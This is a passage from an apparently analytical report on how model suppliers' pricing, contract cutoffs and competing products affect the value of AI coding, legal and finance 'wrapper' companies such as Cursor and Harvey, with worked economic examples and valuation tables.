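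Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host it, but not enough. It took Claude off its free plan and discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to get users to switch.

At a conference that week, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for restricting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners, such as Cursor. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and Claude returned to Windsurf soon after Cognition bought the company.

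Anthropic acted on reports of a sale that never happened, so the risk can begin with a news report. The shortage of computing power also raises the risk, because a supplier that can't meet all its demand loses almost nothing when it drops a customer and sells the same capacity to someone else.

### OpenAI and Cursor

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, which here meant a change in Cursor's ownership. OpenAI said that 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. Cursor would keep its existing models until the shutoff but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

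OpenAI's stated reasons were about SpaceX, which now includes Twitter and xAI. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it more responsibility for how customers used them.

IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that OpenAI may have feared distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to copy some of its ability without seeing its parameters. Cursor produces a large stream of answers about writing and debugging code, which would be useful for training Grok. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. It also argues that the withdrawal would help OpenAI's own Codex by removing a leading alternative harness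 for the same models. OpenAI did not mention helping Codex as a motive, and outsiders can't tell how much it mattered.

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. tbreak also quotes him as saying that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor.

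Truell said OpenAI handled only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Many people on X did not believe him. The figure could be accurate but misleading, because "traffic" might mean requests, tokens, spending or users. Cursor's autocomplete makes a huge number of small requests, all to Cursor's own model. If traffic means requests and autocomplete makes up 80% of them, OpenAI's 5% would be a quarter of the rest. Truell was also negotiating with OpenAI at the time, so he had a reason to play down its models' importance.

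OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) also describes the agreement as a reversal of the August plan.

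The limited cancellation period may explain why OpenAI gave notice and later returned. If it had let the period pass, it would have been bound to the old contract with a new owner it distrusted. By giving notice, it could negotiate better terms and still leave if the talks failed. OpenAI hasn't said this was its plan, but the result is consistent with it. If its main aim had been to drive developers to Codex, it would have had less reason to supply its newest model in December.

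Cursor kept the models it already had during the dispute, but it waited months for OpenAI's newest ones. It had advantages that most wrapper companies lack. SpaceX's computers run Cursor's own models, and IDC thinks Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computing power may explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after cutting off Windsurf. An appraiser of an independent company should not assume that other suppliers would step in so quickly.

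### What a user's own API key can restore

Before the new agreement, OpenAI published instructions for developers who wanted to keep using its models in Cursor. They could enter their own OpenAI API key, connect through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or install Codex as an extension.

A key restores chat and agents that run on the developer's own computer, but not Tab, the Auto setting, cloud agents, scheduled automations, the command-line program, or software that other companies build on Cursor. The cloud connections have the same limits. The Codex extension adds its own agent without changing Cursor's.

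In the forum thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*, Cursor explained that Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 stop working while a user's OpenAI key is switched on. A developer who wanted GPT for planning and Composer for routine edits would have to keep turning the key on and off. Tab, Auto and other suppliers' models still count against the Cursor subscription, according to another thread, *Please describe how OpenAI keys is working*.

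Having customers use their own API keys can make a wrapper company's accounts look better for a while. Suppose a developer on a $20 plan uses $15 of OpenAI tokens a month. If the developer switches to their own key, they pay OpenAI the $15 directly and still pay the wrapper company $20, so the company's gross profit rises by $15. But the developer now pays $35 for the same work and has a good reason to cancel.

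### How a supplier can use its position

Economists call it hold-up when a supplier demands better terms after a buyer has committed to it. Suppose a wrapper company pays a supplier $60 million a year and has tuned its prompts, tools and tests to that supplier's models. An equally good rival charges the same, but switching would cost $12 million in engineering and lost customers. If the company expects to use either supplier for three years, the current one can raise its bill by almost $4 million a year before switching would save money. A company that foresees this may tune less, which makes its product worse even if the supplier never raises the price.

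Double marginalisation is a separate problem that occurs when two companies in a chain each add their own margin, even if the supplier makes no threats and keeps its terms the same. Suppose a wrapper company sells a coding assistant that would have no subscribers at $100 a month and would gain 1,000 for every dollar cut from that price. The supplier spends $20 a month per subscriber to run the model, and the wrapper company's only cost is what it pays the supplier.

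| Market | Supplier charges | Customer pays | Subscribers | Supplier's monthly profit | Wrapper companies' monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, one wrapper company | $60 | $80 | 20,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| One company does both | – | $60 | 40,000 | $1.6 million in total | – |
| Competing suppliers, one wrapper company | $20 | $60 | 40,000 | 0 | $1.6 million |
| One supplier, competing identical wrappers | $60 | $60 | 40,000 | $1.6 million | 0 |

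In the first row, the two companies together earn $400,000 a month less than a single company would, and customers pay $20 more. They could avoid the loss with a contract under which the model supplier charges a fixed fee and sells tokens at cost. Discounts for large commitments bring pricing closer to that arrangement.

The last two rows show how much a wrapper company's value can depend on who faces competition. The product, customers and running costs are the same in both, but the wrapper's profit is $1.6 million in one and zero in the other. Real markets are less extreme, since products differ and suppliers don't sell at cost.

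Foreclosure occurs when a supplier withholds an input from a company it competes with. Suppose a supplier earns $8 a month in gross profit on each of a wrapper company's 100,000 users, and would earn $20 on each one who switched to its own product. Cutting the company off would cost the supplier $800,000 a month, so the supplier would profit only if more than 40,000 users switched. If the wrapper company offers other good models and only 15,000 users switch, the supplier is $500,000 a month worse off.

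Offering a choice of models protects a wrapper company even if most of its customers use only one. The protection is weaker when the supplier is short of computing power, because it can sell the freed capacity to other buyers. Cutting off one customer may also lead the supplier's other customers to spread their use across more suppliers, which gives it a reason not to.

### What two formal models add

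Two papers study these relationships mathematically. Xu and colleagues, discussed earlier, analyse an established supplier and one wrapper company over two periods, and a rival supplier enters in the second. The established supplier sets its fee and its openness, meaning how much documentation, tooling and other material it publishes. Openness encourages use by making the supplier's model easier to adapt, but some of that material also helps the wrapper company adapt the rival's model later.

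In the second period, the cost of adapting a model to reach quality *Q* is

staying: *cQ*² / ((1 + *kA*)(1 + *h*))

leaving: *cQ*² / ((1 + *g*)(1 + *h*))

Here *c* sets the general level of cost, *A* is how much the company used the old model in the first period, and *k* is how much it learned from each unit of use. *g* is the old supplier's openness in the first period, and *h* is the openness both suppliers choose in the second. If the fees are equal, the company stays when *kA* is at least *g*, so its experience with the old model must save it at least as much as the published material saves it on the new one.

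The paper's profit formula also gives a rough idea of what that experience is worth to the supplier. The wrapper company's profit is proportional to the efficiency factor times the square of its margin per unit of use (revenue minus the supplier's fee). Suppose 1 + *kA* is 1.5, 1 + *g* is 1.3, each unit brings the company $10, and the rival charges $4 per unit. The old supplier can then charge up to about $4.41, or 10% more than the rival, before the company would earn more by switching.

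If learning is weak, the supplier in the paper charges a high fee, opens up fully and accepts that the company will leave. If learning is stronger, the supplier keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make leaving harder. Once learning passes a higher threshold, the supplier charges a low fee at first to make the company dependent. In one numerical example, the first-period fee falls from 2.5 to 0.5 when *k* passes about 0.24.

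The supplier in this model doesn't raise its fee later, because the paper assumes that learning is too weak to keep the company paying the high fee once a cheaper rival exists. The supplier instead earns its money back through continued use at the low fee. For an appraiser, low token prices may therefore mean either that suppliers have little power or that a supplier expects the customer to become dependent.

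The paper also assumes that the rival models are about equally capable, and that the wrapper company considers only current profit when deciding how much to adapt. A company that looked further ahead might deliberately keep some of its work on a second supplier. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the dependence by giving new adaptation tasks on both that model and a rival to teams with different amounts of experience of the first, then comparing the costs. If experienced teams are faster on the old model but no faster on the new one, little of what they know would carry over if the company switched.

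Merging the supplier and the wrapper company removes the fee between them. In the paper's main case, it also ties the product to the supplier's model. Their joint profit rises if learning is strong enough, but it can fall if learning is weak, because they may give up a rival model that is cheaper to adapt. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is less restrictive, since Cursor still offers Claude, Gemini and GPT alongside Grok. If the suppliers of those rival models left, Cursor would be tied to SpaceX's model, as in the paper's main case.

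*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies one supplier that sells to two competing wrapper companies. The supplier charges for fine-tuning, which is further training on a company's own data, and for each use of the finished model. The wrapper companies decide how much data to prepare and train on, see each other's quality, and then set prices. Customers respond to a product's price and quality, and to how each compares with the rival's.

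The effect on wrapper companies depends on how they compete. In the paper's model, stronger competition on quality always lowers their profits and raises the supplier's, because each of the two companies pays for more fine-tuning to get ahead of the other and the supplier collects from both. For example, raising the measure of quality competition from 0.5 to 2 lowers each wrapper company's profit by about 15% and raises the supplier's by about 8%. This example assumes that the measure of price competition is 1, the base model's quality is 0 and both cost coefficients are 2.

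Price competition can raise the wrapper companies' profits. When customers care more about price, fine-tuning becomes less worthwhile, so the supplier charges less for it to encourage its use. Qian and colleagues also find that cheaper computing raises the supplier's profit but can lower the wrappers', which is another reason not to count on falling token costs.

Coding assistants compete heavily on quality, so the first result seems more relevant. But the single supplier is a strong assumption, since companies like Cursor can buy from several, and coding assistants do much of their adaptation in the harness. Neither paper includes a supplier that competes with its own customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so both probably understate the risk to these wrapper companies.

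### What suppliers have charged

Suppliers have both raised and lowered their prices since 2025. The table gives prices per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| Date | Supplier | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | o3 falls from $10 and $40 to $2 and $8 |
| June 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash input doubles from 15 to 30 cents; output without reasoning rises from 60 cents to $2.50, and with reasoning falls from $3.50 to $2.50 |
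| November 2025 | Anthropic | Opus 4.5 costs $5 and $25, compared with $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 costs $1.75 and $14, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 and $15 |

Only Google raised the price of a model that customers were already using, and it did so when the model left preview. OpenAI kept its older models' prices the same but charged more for GPT-5.2 and more again for GPT-5.4, so the input price of its main model doubled in seven months.

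A supplier can also raise a company's bill without changing the price per token. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the previous version's price but changed how the model divides text into tokens, so the same text could produce up to 35% more tokens. Suppliers also charge a premium for faster or more reliable service, which a company may have to buy if its customers won't tolerate delays. An appraiser should therefore track the cost of a completed task over time as well as list prices.

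If a company pays 40% of its revenue to one supplier and the supplier raises its prices by 20%, the company's gross margin falls by eight points. A company that started with a margin of 25% would lose almost a third of its gross profit, unless it could pass the increase on to customers or move some of the work to another supplier.

### What limits a supplier

Competition between suppliers is the strongest limit on price rises. A supplier can't charge much more than the price of the next best model plus the value of its own model's advantage and the cost of switching. That advantage may last only a few months, but a wrapper company whose customers want the leading model can't easily wait for rivals to catch up.

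Suppliers may also depend on one another, or on the same data centres. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map who provides models, computing power, money and other resources to whom. A company that buys from two suppliers can use a map like this to check whether both rent computers from the same place. The map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals, as Cen and colleagues note.

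Open-weight models are a fallback that no supplier can take away, and they limit what suppliers can charge for ordinary work. The limit is weaker for difficult tasks, where customers want the best model. A company that has never run an open-weight model for its customers would also have to rent computers and adapt its harness in a hurry if it had to switch.

Contracts can fix prices, reserve capacity and guarantee notice. Cursor's custom contract gave it 76 days' notice, while Windsurf got less than five. But the right to use existing models loses value quickly when suppliers release new ones every few months. OpenAI could withhold Astra from Cursor without breaching the contract, so a contract needs a separate clause covering future models.

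A supplier that depends on a wrapper company's payments has more to lose from a dispute. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together provided about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's roughly $4 billion in annualised revenue, or nearly a third.

By the following spring, Cursor mattered much less to Anthropic because, although Cursor was growing very fast, Anthropic was growing faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026. Cursor's was about $2.7 billion in March, and its gross margin was near zero, so its serving costs were about equal to its revenue. Even if Cursor had paid all of those costs to Anthropic, they would have made up only about 9% of Anthropic's revenue.

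An appraiser can look for this kind of dependence in the accounts of listed suppliers. US accounting rules require a public company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but the company does not have to name the customer.

Competition law offers wrapper companies limited help. US courts generally let a company choose its customers, with a narrow exception that may apply when a monopolist ends a profitable relationship to harm a rival. European law can require a dominant company to supply an input that its rivals cannot do without, but it is hard to argue that a model meets that test when several suppliers sell similar ones. A case can also take years, which may be too late for a wrapper company that could lose its customers in months.

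European rules on switching cloud services don't protect a customer whose supplier ends the relationship, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out. They help customers who want to leave, by letting them do so with two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. It is also unsettled whether a model API counts as a cloud service under these rules.

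### What to check

An appraiser should ask for the supply contracts themselves, since a summary may leave out the clauses that matter most.

1. **Share of use by supplier.** Ask for each supplier's share of requests, tokens, spending and gross profit, with autocomplete listed separately. Also ask what share of customers use one supplier's models for most of their work, because they are the likeliest to leave with it.
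2. **Notice and prices.** Find out how much notice each supplier must give before it ends the contract, reduces capacity or raises prices. Compare this with how long the company took to move its customers to a different model the last time it tried.
3. **Future models.** Check whether the company has a right to new models on the day other customers get them, and at what price.
4. **Change of control.** Find out which suppliers can cancel after a sale, for how long, and whether the clause names particular buyers. This matters most when the valuation depends on a sale, because the buyers who can afford a very high price often compete with the company's suppliers.
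5. **Quality lost on the next-best model.** Remove the main supplier's models for a small random group of customers for a few weeks, with their agreement. Measure how much of the agents' work they keep, how often they return and what each finished task costs. If customers who provide half of gross profit rely on one supplier, and a fifth of them would leave without it, a cutoff would cost the company a tenth of its gross profit even if the replacement model cost the same.

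## Judging competition from the suppliers' own products

A model supplier can honour every contract with a wrapper company and still take the wrapper's customers by selling its own application. In coding, the main applications from model suppliers are Claude Code and Codex, which both began as command-line agents for developers.

The supplier's biggest advantage is cost. A wrapper company pays the full or discounted API price for each token, while the supplier pays only for the chips, power and staff that produce it.

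The supplier can also train its model and harness together. IDC expects OpenAI to design future models around the way Codex works, and notes that this is harder when different companies make the model and the harness. The benefit varies a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in Princeton's harness, but Liu and Han found almost no difference between harnesses with the later Opus 5.5.

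The supplier decides where a new model appears first. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in its own product in September 2025 and in the API about a week later. It did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A wrapper company loses few customers to a week's delay, but by then the supplier's engineers may have been adapting their harness to the model for months.

### How a generous subscription squeezes a wrapper

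Suppose a supplier sells a coding subscription for $200 a month that allows up to $1,000 of use, valued at API prices. Each dollar of that use costs the supplier 25 cents to provide. A wrapper company offers the same plan and has negotiated a 20% discount on API prices. The table leaves out all other costs.

| Subscriber | Monthly use at API prices | Supplier's cost | Supplier's profit | Wrapper's cost | Wrapper's profit |
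|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $100 | $25 | $175 | $80 | $120 |
| Average | $400 | $100 | $100 | $320 | −$120 |
| Heaviest | $1,000 | $250 | −$50 | $800 | −$600 |

The supplier earns a 50% gross margin on the average subscriber, while the wrapper company loses $120 on the same subscriber, a situation competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. To break even, the wrapper company would have to charge $320 or hold average use to $250.

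In this example, the supplier loses money only on people who use more than $800 a month, although people often call such plans subsidised. Forbes reported in March 2026 that a $200 Claude Code subscriber could use about $5,000 of computing, up from $2,000 the year before by Cursor's estimate. Those figures probably use API prices. At 25 cents on the dollar, $5,000 of use would cost Anthropic $1,250, still far more than the $200 subscription, but only for a subscriber who uses the whole allowance.

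If the supplier runs short of computing power, however, it could sell the tokens an average subscriber uses to API customers for $400 a month, so the $200 subscription costs it $200 a month in lost revenue. A supplier that keeps such a plan during a shortage is giving up that revenue for market share. An appraiser should therefore check whether the supplier has spare capacity. If it does, the plan can be profitable and last indefinitely.

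The squeeze also depends on suppliers preventing wrapper companies from using the cheap subscription tokens. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools from running on its customers' Claude subscriptions, so anyone who wanted to use Claude in those tools had to pay API prices.

Competition between suppliers can worsen the squeeze on a wrapper company even if neither supplier is targeting it. In July 2026, a few hours after OpenAI announced that its agents had passed seven million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. If average use in the example also rose by half, the supplier would still make $50 on each average subscriber, but the wrapper company's loss would grow from $120 to $280.

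### The coding market from 2025 to late 2026

Claude Code appeared as a preview in February 2025 and became generally available in May. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April. GitHub Copilot had reached a run rate of $400 million in November 2024, and Cursor's was about $200 million by April 2025, so the established products had a long lead.

Codex started slowly. 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI treating it as a research project, with fewer resources than ChatGPT and poor support for Windows. Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026.

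Claude Code grew much faster. Its run rate reached $1 billion in November 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Asplund credits that model with getting developers to hand over whole tasks instead of editing with AI's help, and says that Claude Code overtook Cursor late that year. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic reported a run rate above $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. That suggests roughly $1.2 billion at New Year, about the same as Cursor, so any lead was tiny.

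| Product | 2025 or earlier | January–February 2026 | April–May 2026 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1 billion (November) | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $15.1 billion |
| Codex | – | $1 billion | – | – |
| Cursor | $1.2 billion (December) | $2 billion | $3 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Cognition | About $155 million (mid-2025) | – | $492 million | – |
| GitHub Copilot | $400 million (November 2024) | – | – | – |

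Cursor's last figure is the most reliable of these because it comes from SpaceX's accounts. Ehsan reports that Cursor added $608 million of revenue between 14 August and 30 September, an annual rate of about $4.6 billion. Cognition's 2025 figure combines its Devin agent with Windsurf, which it was then buying.

Claude Code's August figure is an estimate by TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, quoted in DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). The firm's estimates rose only from $14.3 billion on 6 July to $14.4 billion on 27 July. Over about the same period, Anthropic's total annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Either Anthropic's other products were growing much faster than Claude Code, or TickerTrends was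 missing some of Claude Code's revenue. One Claude subscription can cover both chat and coding, so any split of subscription revenue between them is partly arbitrary.

The Codex figure needs even more caution. An annual run rate of $1 billion from 600,000 weekly users works out to about $140 per user per month, but a ChatGPT plan that included Codex cost $20 a month. The total probably includes some ChatGPT subscriptions or API sales that OpenAI would have had without Codex.

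There is no comparable recent figure for GitHub Copilot, but Microsoft said in January 2026 that it had 4.7 million paying subscribers. At $10 a month for individuals and $19 for business seats, those subscribers would bring in between $560 million and $1.1 billion a year, or more if many were on the more expensive enterprise plan. Use has grown since then. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that GitHub customers more than doubled the credits they spent on agents in the quarter to September 2026 (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

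Asplund writes that Cursor responded to Claude Code by declaring a state of emergency and giving priority to its own model. A company that runs its own model can afford to offer a more generous plan, because it pays something closer to the supplier's cost than to the API price. But training a model good enough to replace Claude takes far more computing power than Cursor had. In April 2026, Cursor gave SpaceX, which owns both a model and an application, an option to buy the company and gained access to SpaceX's data centres.

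### Codex's recovery and what it did to the others

Codex recovered in the first half of 2026, after OpenAI released a desktop app and better models. By June it had more than five million weekly users, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). OpenAI's head of Codex announced 20 million in August. By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, together had more than 40 million, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

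The later counts of Codex users are higher than the number of programmers who switched, because they include people who use an agent for tasks such as making spreadsheets and were never likely to buy Cursor. About a fifth of Codex's users were not developers in June, even before OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app in July.

Claude Code's growth slowed as Codex grew. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites TickerTrends' estimates that Claude Code grew 5.2% and Codex grew 20.8% over the four weeks to 10 August. The article attributes the slowdown to Claude Code having already signed up most of the developers who were easy to convert. Nobody has published how many of Codex's new users became well-paying business customers, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) that the company's enterprise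 business as a whole doubled in the third quarter.

The suppliers took most of the market's growth. From New Year to August, Claude Code's run rate grew about twelvefold while Cursor's nearly quadrupled. Rojas reports that one company's coding assistant won more than half of the $34 billion enterprises spent on AI coding in 2026. That company is presumably Anthropic, and its share is at least $17 billion. Two companies together hold 70%, so the second has at most $6.8 billion.

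The $17 billion looks too high for Claude Code alone. If its growth stayed slow after August, its run rate would average only about $12 billion over the year. The figure may therefore include business spending on API tokens for coding, perhaps through products like Cursor. If so, some of the money counted as the supplier's came from wrapper companies' customers.

Cursor's revenue kept growing despite a strong competing product from a supplier, but the company was barely covering its direct costs in the spring and sold itself within the year. A wrapper company can survive long after a supplier enters its market without ever earning the profits needed to justify its valuation.

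### What happened on earlier platforms

Economists have studied similar conflicts on Amazon, Android and Facebook, where the owner of a platform began to compete with the businesses that sold through it.

In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu recorded about 160,000 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon was selling about 3% of them itself. It tended to choose popular products with good reviews and to avoid those that took sellers more effort to promote and support. They compared the products Amazon had started selling with similar ones it had not. Shipping became cheaper and demand rose for the products Amazon sold, but the sellers who now competed with it were less likely to expand their business on the site.

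The 3% is an average across a catalogue with many slow-selling products, so bestsellers faced a higher risk. Coding assistants are the bestsellers among AI applications, so suppliers are unlikely to overlook them.

Wen Wen and Feng Zhu's *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (2019) compares Android apps that Google was likely to compete with and similar apps that it was not, before and after the threat increased. Developers of the threatened apps updated them less and raised their prices, then cut updates and raised prices further once Google had entered. They moved their effort to new apps and to ones that Google had left alone. A wrapper company that raises its price while releasing fewer improvements may also be collecting what it can from a product it expects to lose, in which case its margin would look excellent for only a year or two.

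A supplier's entry can also help existing companies. Jens Foerderer and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 6,620 Android apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Affected photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update than similar unaffected apps, apparently because Google's launch drew attention to the whole category. Zhuoxin Li and Ashish Agarwal (2017) found that when Facebook integrated Instagram more closely, use of large rival photo apps rose slightly while use of small ones fell sharply.

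These results are consistent with what happened in coding, where Claude Code popularised agents and Cursor's revenue kept rising. But the studies measured updates, prices and use, which are weak evidence of what the companies were worth to their owners.

The comparison with Android also fails in two ways. A wrapper company is safer because it can send its requests to another supplier the same afternoon, while an Android developer could not take an app's users to another operating system. But a model supplier sells its competitor the main input and sets the price, so it can reduce the wrapper company's margins. Google could not do this to a photo app, because it did not charge for every picture the app displayed. The studies are therefore a better guide to which markets suppliers will enter than to how much profit will be left afterwards.

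### The case for staying neutral

At a Fortune conference in December 2025, Cursor's Michael Truell compared the suppliers' coding products to a concept car built around an engine, and Cursor to a production car. The supplier of this year's best model may know little about building the rest of a coding product, and it will always use its own model. An independent company can spend all its time on the product and switch to a different model next year.

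Both halves of this argument have some support. Codex's first year suggests that a supplier with many projects can neglect one of them, and this left Cursor with one fewer serious rival for about ten months. The best model also kept changing. Developers preferred Claude through most of 2025, and then GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 helped OpenAI catch up. A company that standardised on a neutral tool could have switched models each time without retraining its developers.

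Microsoft makes the same case to large companies. In July 2026, Nadella called models "an input" and predicted that customers would prefer sellers who do not learn from their data (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). By October, 90% of queries to Microsoft's Copilot assistant used an automatic mode that chooses a model for each task, which Nadella argued makes the models compete for every prompt. Microsoft would gain if this were true, because it sells neutral products and has a large stake in OpenAI, but the 90% figure suggests that most office workers are happy to let software choose.

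The market evidence for neutrality is weaker in coding. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, Cursor users could try it from a menu, but OpenAI's own agents still gained about two million users in a few days. Many of them were probably new to coding agents, and others wanted the larger allowance, but they did not need a neutral tool to use the new model.

Suppose a developer prefers Claude for planning and GPT for finding bugs. The developer can pay a wrapper company for both or buy two $20 subscriptions directly. However valuable that choice of models is, the wrapper company can't charge much more for it than the second subscription costs, plus something for the inconvenience of using two programs. That limit is low for an individual but higher for a bank, where adding a second seller may take months of security review, so neutrality among suppliers is probably worth most in enterprise contracts.

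*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, which Grogan published in March 2026, took the opposing view. It argued that open-weight models had caught up for most tasks, that training large models no longer protected a company from competition, and that application companies would displace the model suppliers. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled over the next five months, which counts against that forecast. But Willison also cites Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July, in which the older Opus 4.8 took 28% and the more expensive Fable 5 only 8%. Customers weigh cost against quality, which leaves room for a company that helps them choose.

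Cursor's claim to neutrality is weaker now. Truell says the company is "continuing to double down" on model choice, but as Ehsan points out, the Grok name may look like lock-in to developers who came for that choice. New customers also pay extra to use Claude or Gemini. IDC's September analysis found no decisive leader among combinations of model and harness. An independent company that can still offer every model on equal terms may win some of the customers who valued that in Cursor.

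### Law and finance

Harvey sells legal research, drafting and document review to law firms and corporate legal departments. Rogo helps investment bankers research companies and prepare presentations. Hebbia lets financial analysts ask the same questions of hundreds of documents and read the answers in a grid. All three depend mainly on suppliers' models.

The suppliers have entered both finance and law. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025, which connects to data providers such as FactSet and PitchBook. At the end of January 2026, it released a legal plugin for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The plugin reviews contracts and sorts confidentiality agreements. A few days later, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which own the largest legal databases, fell by more than 10% in a day.

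Revenue is better evidence of what customers did than share prices, which reflect investors' fears. Harvey's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in August 2025 and reached about $190 million by the end of the year, even though lawyers could use ChatGPT and Claude directly throughout that period. But the $190 million figure dates from just before the legal plugin was released, so it doesn't reflect the plugin's effect. Investors still raised Harvey's valuation again in March 2026.

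Less evidence is available in finance. Hebbia had about $13 million of annual recurring revenue in mid-2024, a year before Anthropic launched its finance product in July 2025, and Rogo has mostly publicised growth rates and customer numbers. An appraiser of either company should ask for its monthly revenue since that launch, split between customers who also pay for Claude or ChatGPT and those who do not.

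Legal and financial products are less exposed to the cost squeeze, because model use is a smaller part of their price. Suppose a legal seat costs $1,000 a month and uses $100 of tokens at API prices. With the same costs as in the coding example, the wrapper company pays $80 for those tokens and the supplier pays $25. The supplier's advantage is $55, or 5.5% of the price. In the coding example, the advantage was $220 on the average subscriber, more than the whole subscription price.

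A high price also gives customers a reason to switch to the supplier's own product. If a $200 general plan with a free legal plugin does the job well enough, a firm with 100 lawyers saves $960,000 a year by cancelling the specialist product. The supplier can win that firm without having lower costs, provided the firm's lawyers trust the cheaper tool with a client's contract.

Lawyers are slower to trust AI tools than programmers are, partly because mistakes in legal work are harder to find. DoNews points out that programmers already had clear tasks, a body of code and tests that show whether the work succeeded. A missed clause in a merger agreement may go unnoticed for years. The suppliers also employ thousands of programmers who use their coding tools all day and point out the faults, but far fewer lawyers or bankers.

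A specialist model gives less protection than it once seemed to. When Harvey added models from Anthropic and Google in May 2025, it reported that seven general models beat its original system on its test of legal work. Alex Baker, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, thinks specialised AI companies are losing the advantage of training their own models for a field, and that software which coordinates the work within the field will last longer. He was speaking in *Beyond the Models*, sponsored content that The Information published in 2026. In the same discussion, the investor Alexa von Tobel favours data that a supplier would not bother to collect, such as health records under strict privacy rules.

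But data protects a company only if the company owns it. Harvey gets much of its US case law through an alliance with LexisNexis, which sells its own legal assistant. Financial products often rely on market data that Anthropic's customers can also connect to Claude. An appraiser who counts such data as protection should check who owns it, when the licence ends, and whether a supplier could sign the same agreement.

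The company's sales records can show whether it is already losing business to its suppliers. An appraiser can take the last fifty contracts the company lost or failed to win, count how many went to a supplier's own product, and do the same for the year before. A rise from two to fifteen would matter even if revenue were still growing, because large customers often decide to leave months before their contracts end.

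## Working out what a valuation assumes

A wrapper company's price implies a forecast of how large and profitable the company will become. An appraiser can work out that forecast with some arithmetic, then judge whether the company's margin, churn and competitors make it believable. The table shows what investors and SpaceX have agreed to pay since mid-2025.

| Date | Event | Valuation | Run rate | Revenue multiple |
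|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cursor, funding round | $9.9 billion | $0.5 billion | 20 |
| November 2025 | Cursor, funding round | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | 29 |
| December 2025 | Lovable, funding round | $6.6 billion | Just over $0.2 billion | 33 |
| March 2026 | Replit, funding round | $9 billion | About $0.47 billion (estimate) | 19 |
| April 2026 | Cursor, SpaceX's option to buy | $60 billion | $2 billion | 30 |
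| May 2026 | Cognition, funding round | $26 billion | $0.49 billion | 53 |
| June 2026 | Cursor, purchase agreed | $60 billion | $4 billion (estimate) | 15 |
| August 2026 | Lovable, funding round | $13.3 billion | Almost $0.6 billion | 22 |
| September 2026 | Cognition, funding round | $48 billion | Almost $0.9 billion | 53 |
| September 2026 | Harvey, funding round | $15.5 billion | Just over $0.4 billion | 39 |
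| December 2026 | Cognition, funding round | $78 billion | Just over $1.4 billion | 56 |

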